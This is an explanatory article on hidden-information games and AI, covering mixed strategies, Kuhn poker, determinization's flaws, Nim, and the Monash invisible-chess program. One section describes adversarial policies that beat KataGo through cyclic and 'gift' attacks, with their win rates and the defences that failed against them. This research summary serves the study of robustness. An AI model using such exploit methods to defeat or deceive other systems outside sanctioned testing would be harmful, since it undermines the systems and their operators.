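# Do chess and Go overstate strategic AI? Testing with hidden pieces and deception, from invisible chess to language models

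## What hidden information changes in a game

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole board and know every move so far. Programs have long played both better than any human. In poker, negotiation, war and many other contests, each side knows something the other does not, and either may try to mislead. Such games have hidden information, which game theorists call imperfect information. Chess variants in which a player cannot see some or all of the enemy's pieces go back to 1899, and since the late 1990s AI researchers have used them to test how far success on a visible board carries over to a partly hidden one.

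People who discuss whether chess and Go overstate AI's strategic ability tend to blur three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that the methods behind the chess and Go programs fail with hidden pieces unless someone adapts them. The second is that AI plays hidden-information games badly. This stopped being true in general once specialised programs beat the best humans at fog of war chess and at Stratego, a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. The third is that a system's score on games with no hidden information predicts little about how well it plays games that have it.

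The suspicion that chess is a special case is old. Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes* reproduces Jacob Bronowski's later account of a wartime taxi conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann denied that chess was a game. Von Neumann called it "a well-defined form of computation", with a right procedure in any position, whereas real life consisted of bluffing and of wondering what the other man expects. The wording is probably Bronowski's reconstruction, but the distinction holds up well, and a few definitions make it exact.

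### Positions, information sets and beliefs

When nothing is hidden, the rule for choosing a good move is simple, even if the calculation is hard. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes it as picking the move that leads to the position of highest value. The value of a chess position (a win, a draw or a loss with best play) does not depend on how the players reached it, so a program can choose its move by analysing only the current position.

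The same paper defines hidden information as information that one agent has and another lacks. The technical term "imperfect information" is slightly broader. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to games in which two players act at the same time, since neither knows the other's choice.

A player who cannot see everything must choose one move for a whole set of possible positions. This information set contains all the positions that the player cannot tell apart, given what they have seen. For example, someone who draws the 2 from a pack of three cards numbered 1 to 3 knows only that the opponent holds the 1 or the 3, so the information set has two members. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that the set often reaches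 a million positions in fog of war chess, and that it can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink back within a few moves.

A belief is the set of probabilities that a player assigns to those positions. Hidden information requires more of a player than working out these probabilities and choosing the move with the best average result, as a very small game shows.

### Two flanks and one guard

An attacker can strike flank A or flank B. The defender has only enough troops to guard one flank and places them in secret. Striking an unguarded flank gains the attacker 1 at A or 0.5 at B, and striking a guarded flank gains nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

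| Attacker's gain | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker strikes B | 0.5 | 0 |

If the attacker could see the troops, the defender would guard A, the attacker would take B, and the result would be 0.5 every time.

When the troops are hidden, no fixed plan is safe. If the defender always guards A, the attacker learns to strike B. The defender then does better to guard B, the attacker switches to A, and the defender returns to guarding A. The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. John Nash proved that, under certain restrictions, every game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* also states that each player's mix in such an equilibrium leaves the other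 player indifferent between the moves that the other is mixing, which makes the equilibrium easy to find here.

If the defender puts the troops at A with probability q, a strike on A scores 1 − q on average, because it scores 1 whenever the troops are at B. A strike on B scores 0.5q on average. The two are equal when 1 − q = 0.5q, which gives q = 2/3, and either strike then scores 1/3 on average.

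If the attacker strikes A with probability p, the attacker's average gain is 0.5(1 − p) when the troops are at A, since only strikes on B succeed, and p when the troops are at B. These are equal when p = 1/3, and both are again 1/3. At equilibrium, the defender guards A two-thirds of the time and the attacker strikes A one-third of the time. The value of the game is 1/3, meaning that the attacker can guarantee that average gain and the defender can prevent a higher one. Secrecy lowers the defender's average loss by 1/6 a round compared with the open game.

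The attacker strikes the more valuable flank less often because the defender guards it more often. If flanks A and B are worth a and b, the attacker strikes A with probability b/(a + b) and the defender guards it with probability a/(a + b), by the same algebra. Williams (1954), in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a RAND Corporation primer on game theory, works through a similar game with two installations, one worth three times the other. The defender should favour the more valuable one by three to one, and the attacker should favour the less valuable one by the same odds.

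Williams also describes a pair of bombers, only one of which carries the bomb. If attacked, the carrier has a 60 per cent chance of surviving in the exposed position and an 80 per cent chance in the protected one. The bomb should ride in the protected position two times in three, and the enemy fighter should attack that position two times in three, although a hit is less likely there. The fighter therefore mostly goes where the bomb is, whereas the attacker in the flank game mostly goes where the troops are not. This difference comes from the payoffs, not from a general rule about valuable targets.

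Randomizing also changes what a player needs to keep secret. Williams points out that the opponent can safely know the exact odds of each choice and every past move. Only the next choice must stay hidden, and a chance device keeps it hidden because even the player doesn't know it in advance.

An attacker with no information might instead assume that each flank is equally likely to be guarded. A strike on A is then worth 0.5 and a strike on B 0.25, so the attacker always strikes A. This would be the best reply if the defender really did toss a coin. But a defender who notices the habit leaves the troops at A, and the attacker gets 0 from then on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* likewise notes that a player who foresees the opponent's best reaction does much better than one who assumes that the opponent will move with some fixed probability.

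Exploitability measures this weakness as how far a player's result falls below the game's equilibrium value against an opponent who knows the player's strategy and replies as well as possible. For four attackers, it works out as follows.

| Attacker's plan | Gain if A is guarded | Gain if B is guarded | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Always strike B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
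| Toss a coin | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/12 |
| Strike A one time in three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Both fixed plans are as exploitable as a plan can be in this game, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. Even choosing by coin toss reduces exploitability by three quarters.

A match against one opponent may not reveal any of this. If the defender plays the equilibrium mix, an attacker who always strikes A still averages 1/3, the same as an attacker who mixes correctly, because the defender's mix makes both flanks equally good. Williams notes that in every two-by-two game that calls for mixing, one player's good mix keeps the average the same whatever the other does. To exploit an attacker who always strikes A, the defender has to abandon the safe mix, and a defender who always guards A loses 0.5 a round to an attacker who notices.

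Exploitability is therefore the more thorough measure, but it is harder to obtain. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate exploitability* that calculating it exactly requires searching the entire game tree for the best reply, which is impractical in large games. Researchers often use match results instead, which are also noisier. Sokota and colleagues chose a long series for their Stratego match partly because good play in Stratego involves so much randomizing that competent players beat the best more often than in chess.

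### Bluffing without psychology

In the flank game each side moves once, so neither can learn from the other's move. With a second move, players can learn from each other's actions and therefore mislead each other. The smallest well-known example is a three-card poker game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved completely.

In Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, each player puts in one unit and draws one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. They then take turns to bet one more unit or pass. After two bets or two passes in a row, the higher card wins. A player who passes after a bet gives up the hand and loses the first unit.

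The first player has many equally good strategies. In one of them, the player opens by betting every time with the 3 and one time in three with the 1. Betting with the 1 is a bluff, because it is the worst card in the pack.

Suppose the second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. Before the bet, the first player was equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3. But the first player bets three times as often with the 3, so after a bet the chance of the 3 is three quarters and the chance of the 1 is one quarter. Calling wins 2 units a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 1. Giving up the hand also loses 1. The second player is therefore indifferent between the two, and at equilibrium calls one time in three.

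At that rate of calling, the first player loses 1 unit on average with the lowest card, whether they bluff or pass. Bluffing with it helps them win more when they hold the 3. If they bet only with the 3, the second player would always fold the 2, and the 3 would win no more than the opening stake.

This is deception in the sense that matters for the games ahead, which is play or speech that leads an opponent to a false belief. It needs no intent. The second player may know the first player's strategy exactly, including how often they bluff, and hold the most accurate belief the evidence allows. When the first player bluffs with the 1, the second player will still think the card is likely the 3. Kuhn also found the reverse in optimal play, passing with the 3, which he called underbidding.

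How much deception helps a player depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn varied the bet and found that the first player should never bluff when it exceeds the opening stake, and that neither player should bluff when it is exactly twice that stake.

The example also shows why analyzing one position at a time, which suits chess, works poorly in games with hidden information. A player should bet with the 1 a third as often as with the 3, even though the player never holds both. Zhang and Sandholm make the general point that the best action in one situation can depend on what the same player would do in a completely different one. They also warn against assuming that the opponent can see everything, a cautious shortcut used in some earlier programs for hidden-piece chess. A program built that way cannot bluff, because bluffing is pointless against an opponent who sees the cards.

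### Chance, hidden facts and opponents

"Uncertainty" covers several different difficulties, and a system may handle one well and another badly.

Chance is the mildest kind of uncertainty in a game. In backgammon the dice are unpredictable, but both players see the same board and the same roll, so a player can evaluate a move by averaging over the possible rolls. Zhang and Sandholm note that Chinese dark chess, unlike the fog of war game also called "dark chess", has no private information. Its pieces start face down for both players, so turning one over is a chance event that both players see.

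Sometimes no opponent controls the hidden fact. Williams describes a photographer who cannot remember whether he diluted his developer. Fifteen minutes in the bath scores 10 if the developer is at full strength and 6 if it is dilute, while thirty minutes scores 2 or 9. If he thinks the two cases equally likely, fifteen minutes averages 8 and thirty averages 5.5. He can safely choose fifteen every time. The reasoning that ruined the attacker works here because the developer's strength does not depend on the photographer's habits.

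Hidden information becomes harder to handle when an opponent chooses the hidden fact or controls what others see of it. Suppose the defender in the flank game can light campfires anywhere without penalty. An attacker who always strikes away from the fires lets the defender decide where the attack comes. An attacker who ignores the fires and keeps to the one-in-three mix still gets 1/3.

Poker combines all of this, since the cards are dealt at random, each player hides one, and bets influence what the other believes. The chess variants below involve no chance, so all the uncertainty comes from what the opponent has done. A player's beliefs can therefore be no better than their idea of how the opponent thinks.

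Chess variants with hidden information differ in what they conceal. Bud, Albrecht and colleagues (2001), in *Playing "Invisible Chess" with Information-Theoretic Advisors*, made the number of unseen pieces adjustable so that the experimenter could set the amount of uncertainty. In Johns Hopkins APL's *Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, players must choose where on the board to look. Regent Chess, which Joshi (2026) used to test language models in *Confident at the moment of action*, leaves every piece visible and hides only which one matters.

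| Variant | What a player cannot see |
|---|---|
| Invisible chess | Where certain chosen enemy pieces stand; the player learns which of them moved, but not from where or to where |
| Kriegspiel | Any enemy piece; an umpire rules on whether each attempted move is legal and announces checks and captures |
| Reconnaissance blind chess | Enemy pieces, apart from what a private look at one three-by-three area reveals each turn |
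| Fog of war chess | Whatever lies beyond the player's own pieces and the squares they can move to |
| Regent Chess | Which enemy piece secretly holds royal status, and so loses the game on capture; the owner can move that status to another piece unannounced |

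## How programs mastered chess and Go, 1948 to 2018, and where those methods fail

Chess suited early AI researchers because its rules were short and exact, and because most people already saw strong play as a sign of intellect. Progress was also easy to measure, since a program could play rated humans. Alan Turing began work on a chess program in 1948, before any computer could run it, and Claude Shannon published a design for one in 1950. Bud and colleagues attribute the long use of chess in AI research to its strategic complexity and to how well researchers understood it.

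In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues recall in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that Kasparov described moments when the machine's moves seemed creative. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that year that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies.

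Bud and colleagues objected to chess as a general test because the best programs relied on rules and strategies that people had written for chess alone, and because both players could see the whole board. Barney Pell had addressed the first problem in 1993 with Metagame, a system that generated new chess-like games so that nobody could tune a program for one of them in advance.

Google DeepMind later answered the hand-coding objection much more fully with its own programs. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, though its one loss hinted at a weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo had not anticipated Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to an error by the program. AlphaZero (2017 to 2018) then reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, learning from its own games instead of human ones. According to Ars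 Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026), DeepMind seemed to have found a way to tackle any game. But nothing is hidden from the players in any of these three games, so AlphaZero did not address the other objection.

### From minimax to self-play

In a game with every piece in view and no dice or cards, one could in theory draw a tree of every possible continuation and mark which side wins at each ending. Bradberry's *Introduction to Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes finding the best play as a search of this tree that alternates between the two players' choices, a method called minimax.

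Suppose a program must choose between moves A and B. After A, the opponent's replies lead to positions worth +3 or −1 to the program. After B, they lead to +1 or +0.5. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the program, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5, and the program plays B. If it examines B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, without examining any others.

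No program can search the whole tree of chess. Bud and colleagues give the standard estimate of about 35 legal moves per position and 50 moves by each player, which makes 35<sup>100</sup> positions, or roughly 10<sup>154</sup>. Programs therefore stop searching after some number of moves and apply an evaluation function, which scores a position without playing it out. A simple one counts the pieces, and stronger ones add terms for features such as king safety and pawn structure.

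This worked much less well for Go, where there are more moves to consider and counting stones is a poor guide to who is ahead. Go programs improved with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many games from it to the end, at first with random moves, and tries moves that have done well more often. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) noted in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* that attempts to repeat this success in chess had failed.

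AlphaZero made tree search work for both games by replacing the random playouts with a neural network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the same design in KataGo, an open-source Go program. The network has two outputs: a policy, which gives a probability to each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. On its way down the tree, the search picks the move with the highest score under a rule of this kind:

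score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, a move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.5 and 80 tries scores 0.61. A move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.2 and 10 tries scores 0.68, so the search tries it next. The rule favours moves that have done well but also returns to plausible moves that the search has rarely tried.

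The program then trains by playing itself, choosing each move by search. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training pushes the policy towards the outcome of the search. It also pushes the value towards the result of the game. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

These methods all work because, in a visible game, a position's value depends only on the part of the game tree below it, as Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) note in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*. An evaluation function can therefore give each board a single number.

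### Guessing the hidden pieces

An obvious way to use a chess program when some pieces are hidden is to guess where they are. The program places the hidden pieces at random, consistent with the information available to it, and solves that position as if everything were visible. It repeats this for many other guesses and picks the move with the best average result. This method is called determinization, or Perfect Information Monte Carlo in research on card games.

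In 1998 Ian Frank and David Basin showed that determinization is prone to two kinds of error, however many guesses it averages. The first is strategy fusion. Suppose a hidden switch points left or right with equal probability. A player can take a safe move that scores 0.6, or wait. A player who waits then chooses left or right, and scores 1 if the choice matches the switch and 0 if it doesn't.

When the program guesses that the switch points left, its best plan is to wait and then choose left, which scores 1. When it guesses right, its best plan is to wait and then choose right, which also scores 1. The average is 1, so the program waits. But it cannot tell the two cases apart, so it then has to make the same choice whichever way the switch points, and the true value of waiting is 0.5. The program overvalues waiting because it combines two plans, one for each hidden state, into a plan that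 nobody could carry out.

The program would reach the same wrong answer with a thousand guesses as with two. The error does not always lead to a worse move, though. If the safe move were worth 0.4, the program would still overrate waiting but would be right to choose it. Long and colleagues make the same point with their own small game tree.

The example gets worse if the player can also pay 0.1 to look at the switch before choosing.

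| Plan | Determinization's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait, then choose without looking | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pay 0.1 to look, then choose | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Determinization ranks the worst plan first. Looking is the best plan, but each guess assumes the program can already see the switch, so the program has no reason to give up anything to look. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* describes a competition in which no entrant coped with three games, including Battleships in Fog, designed to test whether programs could put a value on information.

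The second error is non-locality, meaning that a position's value can depend on parts of the game tree that play never reached. Suppose the hidden state is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the opponent knows which. The opponent moves first and can win at once in state 1, but the same move loses in state 2, so there the opponent plays on. If the player gets a turn, the state must therefore be 2. A program that searches only from its own turn onward misses this, so it keeps guessing the two states equally often and, in Long and colleagues' version, moves at random.

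Here the program could give state 1 a weight of zero. In Kuhn's three-card poker the right weights are harder to find, because they depend on how often the opponent bluffs, which depends on how often the player calls. Correct weights also do not prevent strategy fusion, since the program in the switch example already had the right probabilities.

### Why guessing still works in some card games

In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998) found that determinization solved 66 per cent of a large set of bridge problems. Their own method, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95 per cent and exposed five errors in the expert text that the problems came from.

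Yet determinization also produced the first good bridge program, Matthew Ginsberg's GIB, which appeared in 1998. Ginsberg described bridge programs from before 1994 as "hopelessly weak". By 2001, GIB had a claim to be the strongest bridge program in the world and played at about the level of human experts. According to Long and colleagues, most of that strength came from determinization, with other techniques correcting some of its mistakes.

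To find out why, Long and colleagues generated small artificial games and played determinization against an equilibrium strategy, with 10,000 games for each setting. Determinization did worst when the final moves could still change the result. In such games, every guess makes it look as if the important decision comes later and the program will get it right, as with the switch. Games also differ in how quickly hidden information comes out. Each card played in bridge narrows down what the others hold, while bets in poker never directly reveal a card.

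Their figures for skat, a three-player German card game, show that determinization can lose little. They compared it with a near-equilibrium solution on 3,000 deals that were still undecided with three tricks left, and it lost 0.42 tournament points per deal. Only about 15 per cent of deals are still undecided at that stage, so the average loss is 0.063 points over all deals, or about 11 points in a 180-deal tournament. That is small compared with the standard deviation of a player's tournament score, which is 778 points.

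Methods for visible games therefore don't always fail when state is hidden. Determinization keeps its flaws in bridge, but it can still produce good play there. Bud and colleagues report that Ginsberg thought trying to hide or glean information was probably not useful in bridge. The flaws seem to matter more in chess with hidden pieces, because a piece that has been seen can disappear from view again, whereas a card stays revealed once someone has played it.

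### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go programs can also fail badly when every stone is visible. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and they capture a group by filling all the empty points next to it. Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

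The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program, which exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training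 the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Self-play had apparently left KataGo with a blind spot that ordinary opponents never reached, and the adversary used it to deceive KataGo even though the whole board was visible. For most of a lost game, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

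People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. By comparison, the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) adds that he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

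AlphaZero may be no less vulnerable. In separate work, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a replica of it. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of games even without search, according to the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, it began to win again.

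*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table lists these results after the two from Wang and colleagues. Every defender in the table searched with well over 64 visits, the level at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman, although the transformer program needed about 32,768 visits to match top humans.

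| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
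| Program after nine training rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine training rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ, and some had far more training than others, so the rows do not rank the defences. More search usually helped the defender. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic attack won 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, down from 65 per cent at 4,096. The separately trained attacker's win rate against the program with nine rounds of training fell from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096 visits. The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped a newly trained attacker.

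In the gift attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. It makes this mistake even though its network trained with that rule and has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

Because the transformer shared the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause, though they did not test this directly. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy would create. They suggest that programs might resist such attacks better if trained with methods from poker and Stratego, which aim for an equilibrium. Research on games with hidden information could therefore help fix programs for games without it.

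Changing the starting position can also make a chess program much weaker. Lomasov and colleagues studied a network that plays without search and has a rating of 2750, which is grandmaster level. It drops to near amateur strength in Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces but leaves everything visible. They could tell from the network's internal activity whether a position contained a knight outpost (a secure advanced square for a knight) with 84 per cent accuracy in standard chess but only 72 per cent in Chess960. A program that searches might recover some of the lost strength.

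### A children's game that defeats self-play

Nim is much simpler than chess and has a complete solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To tell who is winning, a player can write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player about to move is losing. Otherwise, that player has a winning move, which makes every column even.

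Heaps of 1, 3 and 5 counters are 001, 011 and 101 in binary. The columns contain one, one and three 1s, all odd. Removing three counters from the heap of 5 leaves heaps of 1, 3 and 2, or 001, 011 and 010. The columns now contain zero, two and two 1s, all even, so the opponent will lose against correct play.

In *Impartial Games* (2022, published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps, although they would have expected it to manage 50 or more. On larger boards, neither its choice of moves (the policy output) nor its estimate of who was winning (the value output) was better than chance. Adjusting the training settings barely helped.

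Zhou and Riis blame parity, the question of whether a count is odd or even. Changing one digit flips the answer, so a player who sees most but not all of a Nim board may be unable to tell who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chess or Go board usually gives a fair idea. Self-play begins with poor moves, and the results of those games often mislabel the positions in them. A Go network can still learn a rough pattern from such data and improve on it, but a Nim network finds hardly any pattern to start from, so training stalls.

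Giving the network more than the current board can help. *NIM*, an online demonstration of related work by Riis, compares a network given only the current heaps with one also given the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn how to answer the opponent's last change, even though the current heaps contain everything needed to find the winning move.

In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis warns that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. That is fair, but Nim is an extreme case. An ordinary program of a few lines plays it perfectly, and Zhou and Riis acknowledge that in chess, search often makes up for the network's errors.

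Hidden state is therefore not the only reason game-playing systems are brittle, but it does add a separate problem. In the switch example, the program solves every guess perfectly and still chooses the wrong plan, so a better network or a longer search would not help. KataGo and the Nim program instead misjudge positions that an exact minimax search would get right, given enough time. If a chess-trained system loses at a hidden-piece variant, either problem could be the cause. To tell which, an experimenter would also need to test the system on the same positions with the pieces uncovered, ideally against an opponent trained to beat it.

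## Invisible chess, 1999 to 2001

Ariel Bud, David Albrecht, Ann Nicholson and Ingrid Zukerman, at Monash University in Australia, designed a form of chess in which they could choose how much to hide. They introduced the game in *A hybrid architecture for strategically complex imperfect information games* (1999) and reported the main results in a 2001 paper.

The invisible chess researchers objected to the hand-written knowledge in chess programs and to the fully visible board. They also objected to the games other researchers used to study hidden information. Bridge and poker hide a lot, but they thought both games become strategically simple once the cards are face up. Chess would stay hard with or without hidden pieces, and they could build on existing chess programs.

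"Invisible chess" can refer to two different games. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Techniques in the Game of Kriegspiel* (Ciancarini and Favini, 2009) uses it as another name for Kriegspiel, in which players see none of the enemy's pieces. In the Monash game, the experimenter decides which pieces are invisible, from none to all except the kings. The game is ordinary chess when no pieces are invisible, and Bud and colleagues expected it to be about as complex as Kriegspiel when the maximum number are.

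### The rules

Both sides start with a full set of pieces. When an invisible piece moves, the opponent learns which piece it was but not where it came from or where it went. Kings stay visible because hiding them would change the aim of the game.

Players therefore sometimes attempt moves that the real position does not allow. If White tries to move a bishop from c1 to a3 while an invisible black bishop stands on b2, Bud and colleagues call the move impossible. An impossible move is also illegal if the game could not continue after it, for example because it leaves the player's own king in check. A controller that knows the true position rules on every attempted move.

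| Situation | What the controller reveals | Does the player lose the turn? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden piece blocks the player's move | The first hidden piece in the way | Yes |
| A hidden piece checks the player's king | The checking piece | No |
| A player in check tries a move that leaves the king in check | Any hidden pieces giving that check | No, but the player must choose another move |
| A player not in check tries to move into check from a hidden piece | That piece | Yes |
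| A player tries to castle through a hidden piece, or through check from one | That piece | Yes |

Under these rules, a player can test whether a hidden piece blocks a path by trying to move through it, but loses the turn if one does. Giving check with a hidden piece exposes it. Unless that piece is a knight, the checked player also learns that no other hidden piece stands between it and the king.

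Some of what a player learns is hidden from the opponent. If an invisible bishop slides from c1 to h6, its owner learns that the squares in between are empty, and the opponent doesn't know that the owner has learned this.

### How many boards a player must consider

The branching factor of a game is the number of continuations from a typical position, about 35 in chess. For invisible chess, Bud and colleagues multiply this by the number of ways in which the enemy's hidden pieces could be arranged:

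branching factor ≈ 35 × n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> × … × n<sub>m</sub>

Here m is the number of hidden enemy pieces, and each n is the number of squares one of them might occupy. With two such pieces, each on one of four possible squares, there are 4 × 4 = 16 arrangements, and the branching factor is 35 × 16 = 560. With three, there are 64 arrangements, and the branching factor is 2,240.

Four squares is a modest assumption, because an invisible bishop may eventually be on any of the 32 squares of its colour. That uncertainty alone would raise the branching factor to 1,120. An invisible queen may be on any square of the board.

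The paper's estimate for the whole game tree is too low. It assumes that three hidden pieces a side are in play for half the game and gives the size as 2240<sup>50</sup>, or around 10<sup>150</sup>. That power is about 10<sup>167</sup>, and it leaves out the other half of the game. Including the other 50 moves, at 35 choices each, brings the total to roughly 10<sup>245</sup>, compared with 10<sup>154</sup> for ordinary chess.

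These figures measure the work for a program that analyses every possible board separately. A player considering 64 possible boards still has only about 35 moves, and must pick one move for all 64 boards. Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens (2018) later used the size of a game's information sets to describe the complexity of a related variant in *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess*. They point out that these sets grow exponentially when a player does not know what the opponent has chosen to learn.

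Keeping track of the probabilities is a separate problem. With one hidden piece, a player can calculate them exactly by assuming that the piece was equally likely to go to any square it could reach. With several, the player needs a probability for every complete arrangement, because two pieces cannot share a square and one may block another's path. Assuming instead that a piece went to its most likely square is risky, because if the opponent later moves a visible piece there, the player has no idea where the hidden one is.

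Bud and colleagues avoided this calculation by having the controller maintain both sides' beliefs. When it updated the belief about one hidden piece, it used the true positions of the other hidden pieces. Neither side saw these positions directly, but both had more accurate beliefs than a real player could have formed. According to the researchers, this made their results slightly understate the advantage of hidden pieces. The shortcut should matter most when a side has two hidden pieces, because a player facing only one could do the same calculation unaided.

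### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

To reward moves that hide or reveal information, the program needed a number for how uncertain a player was. It used entropy, which Claude Shannon, the designer of the 1950 chess program, had defined two years earlier in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*:

H = −Σ p(X) × log<sub>2</sub> p(X)

In invisible chess, X is a possible board, p(X) is the probability that the player gives it, and the sum runs over all possible boards. H is measured in bits. If a hidden bishop is equally likely to be on any of four squares, H is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find it. H falls to 0.85 bits if the player is 85 per cent sure of one square and gives the other three 5 per cent each, and to zero if the player is certain.

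Shannon derived this formula by requiring that the measure vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total whether someone makes a choice in one step or two. He proved that only this formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit. But he did not think the proof settled the formula's usefulness, and wrote that the real justification of his definitions would "reside in their implications".

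He showed that the combined entropy of two unknowns, such as the positions of two hidden pieces, is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals that sum only when one position gives no clue to the other. He also showed that new information never raises entropy on average, although a particular discovery can. Suppose a player is 90 per cent sure that a bishop is on one square and divides the remaining 10 per cent equally among four others. The entropy is 0.67 bits. If the player checks the likely square and finds it empty, entropy rises to 2 bits. This happens only one time in ten, and otherwise entropy falls to zero, so the average after checking is 0.2 bits.

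### A chess program with two advisors

The player had three advisors, each of which scored every available move. A component called the Maximiser added up each move's scores and chose the move with the highest total.

The strategic advisor was GNU Chess, a free program for ordinary chess that knew nothing about invisible pieces. The Maximiser generated the possible boards, GNU Chess scored each move on each board as if every piece were visible, and the program averaged the scores:

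EU(A) = Σ Utility(A | X) × p(X)

EU(A) is the expected utility of move A, and Utility(A | X) is the score that GNU Chess gives the move on board X. This is determinization, except that instead of sampling possible boards, the program covered as many as time allowed and weighted each by its probability. The researchers had to change GNU Chess to score every move to a fixed depth. A normal chess program saves time by dropping bad moves early, but a move that is bad on one possible board may be the best on another.

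The "move hide" advisor scored a move by how much it would raise the opponent's entropy, and the "move seek" advisor scored it by how much it was expected to lower the player's own entropy. The Maximiser multiplied each score by a weight and added it to EU.

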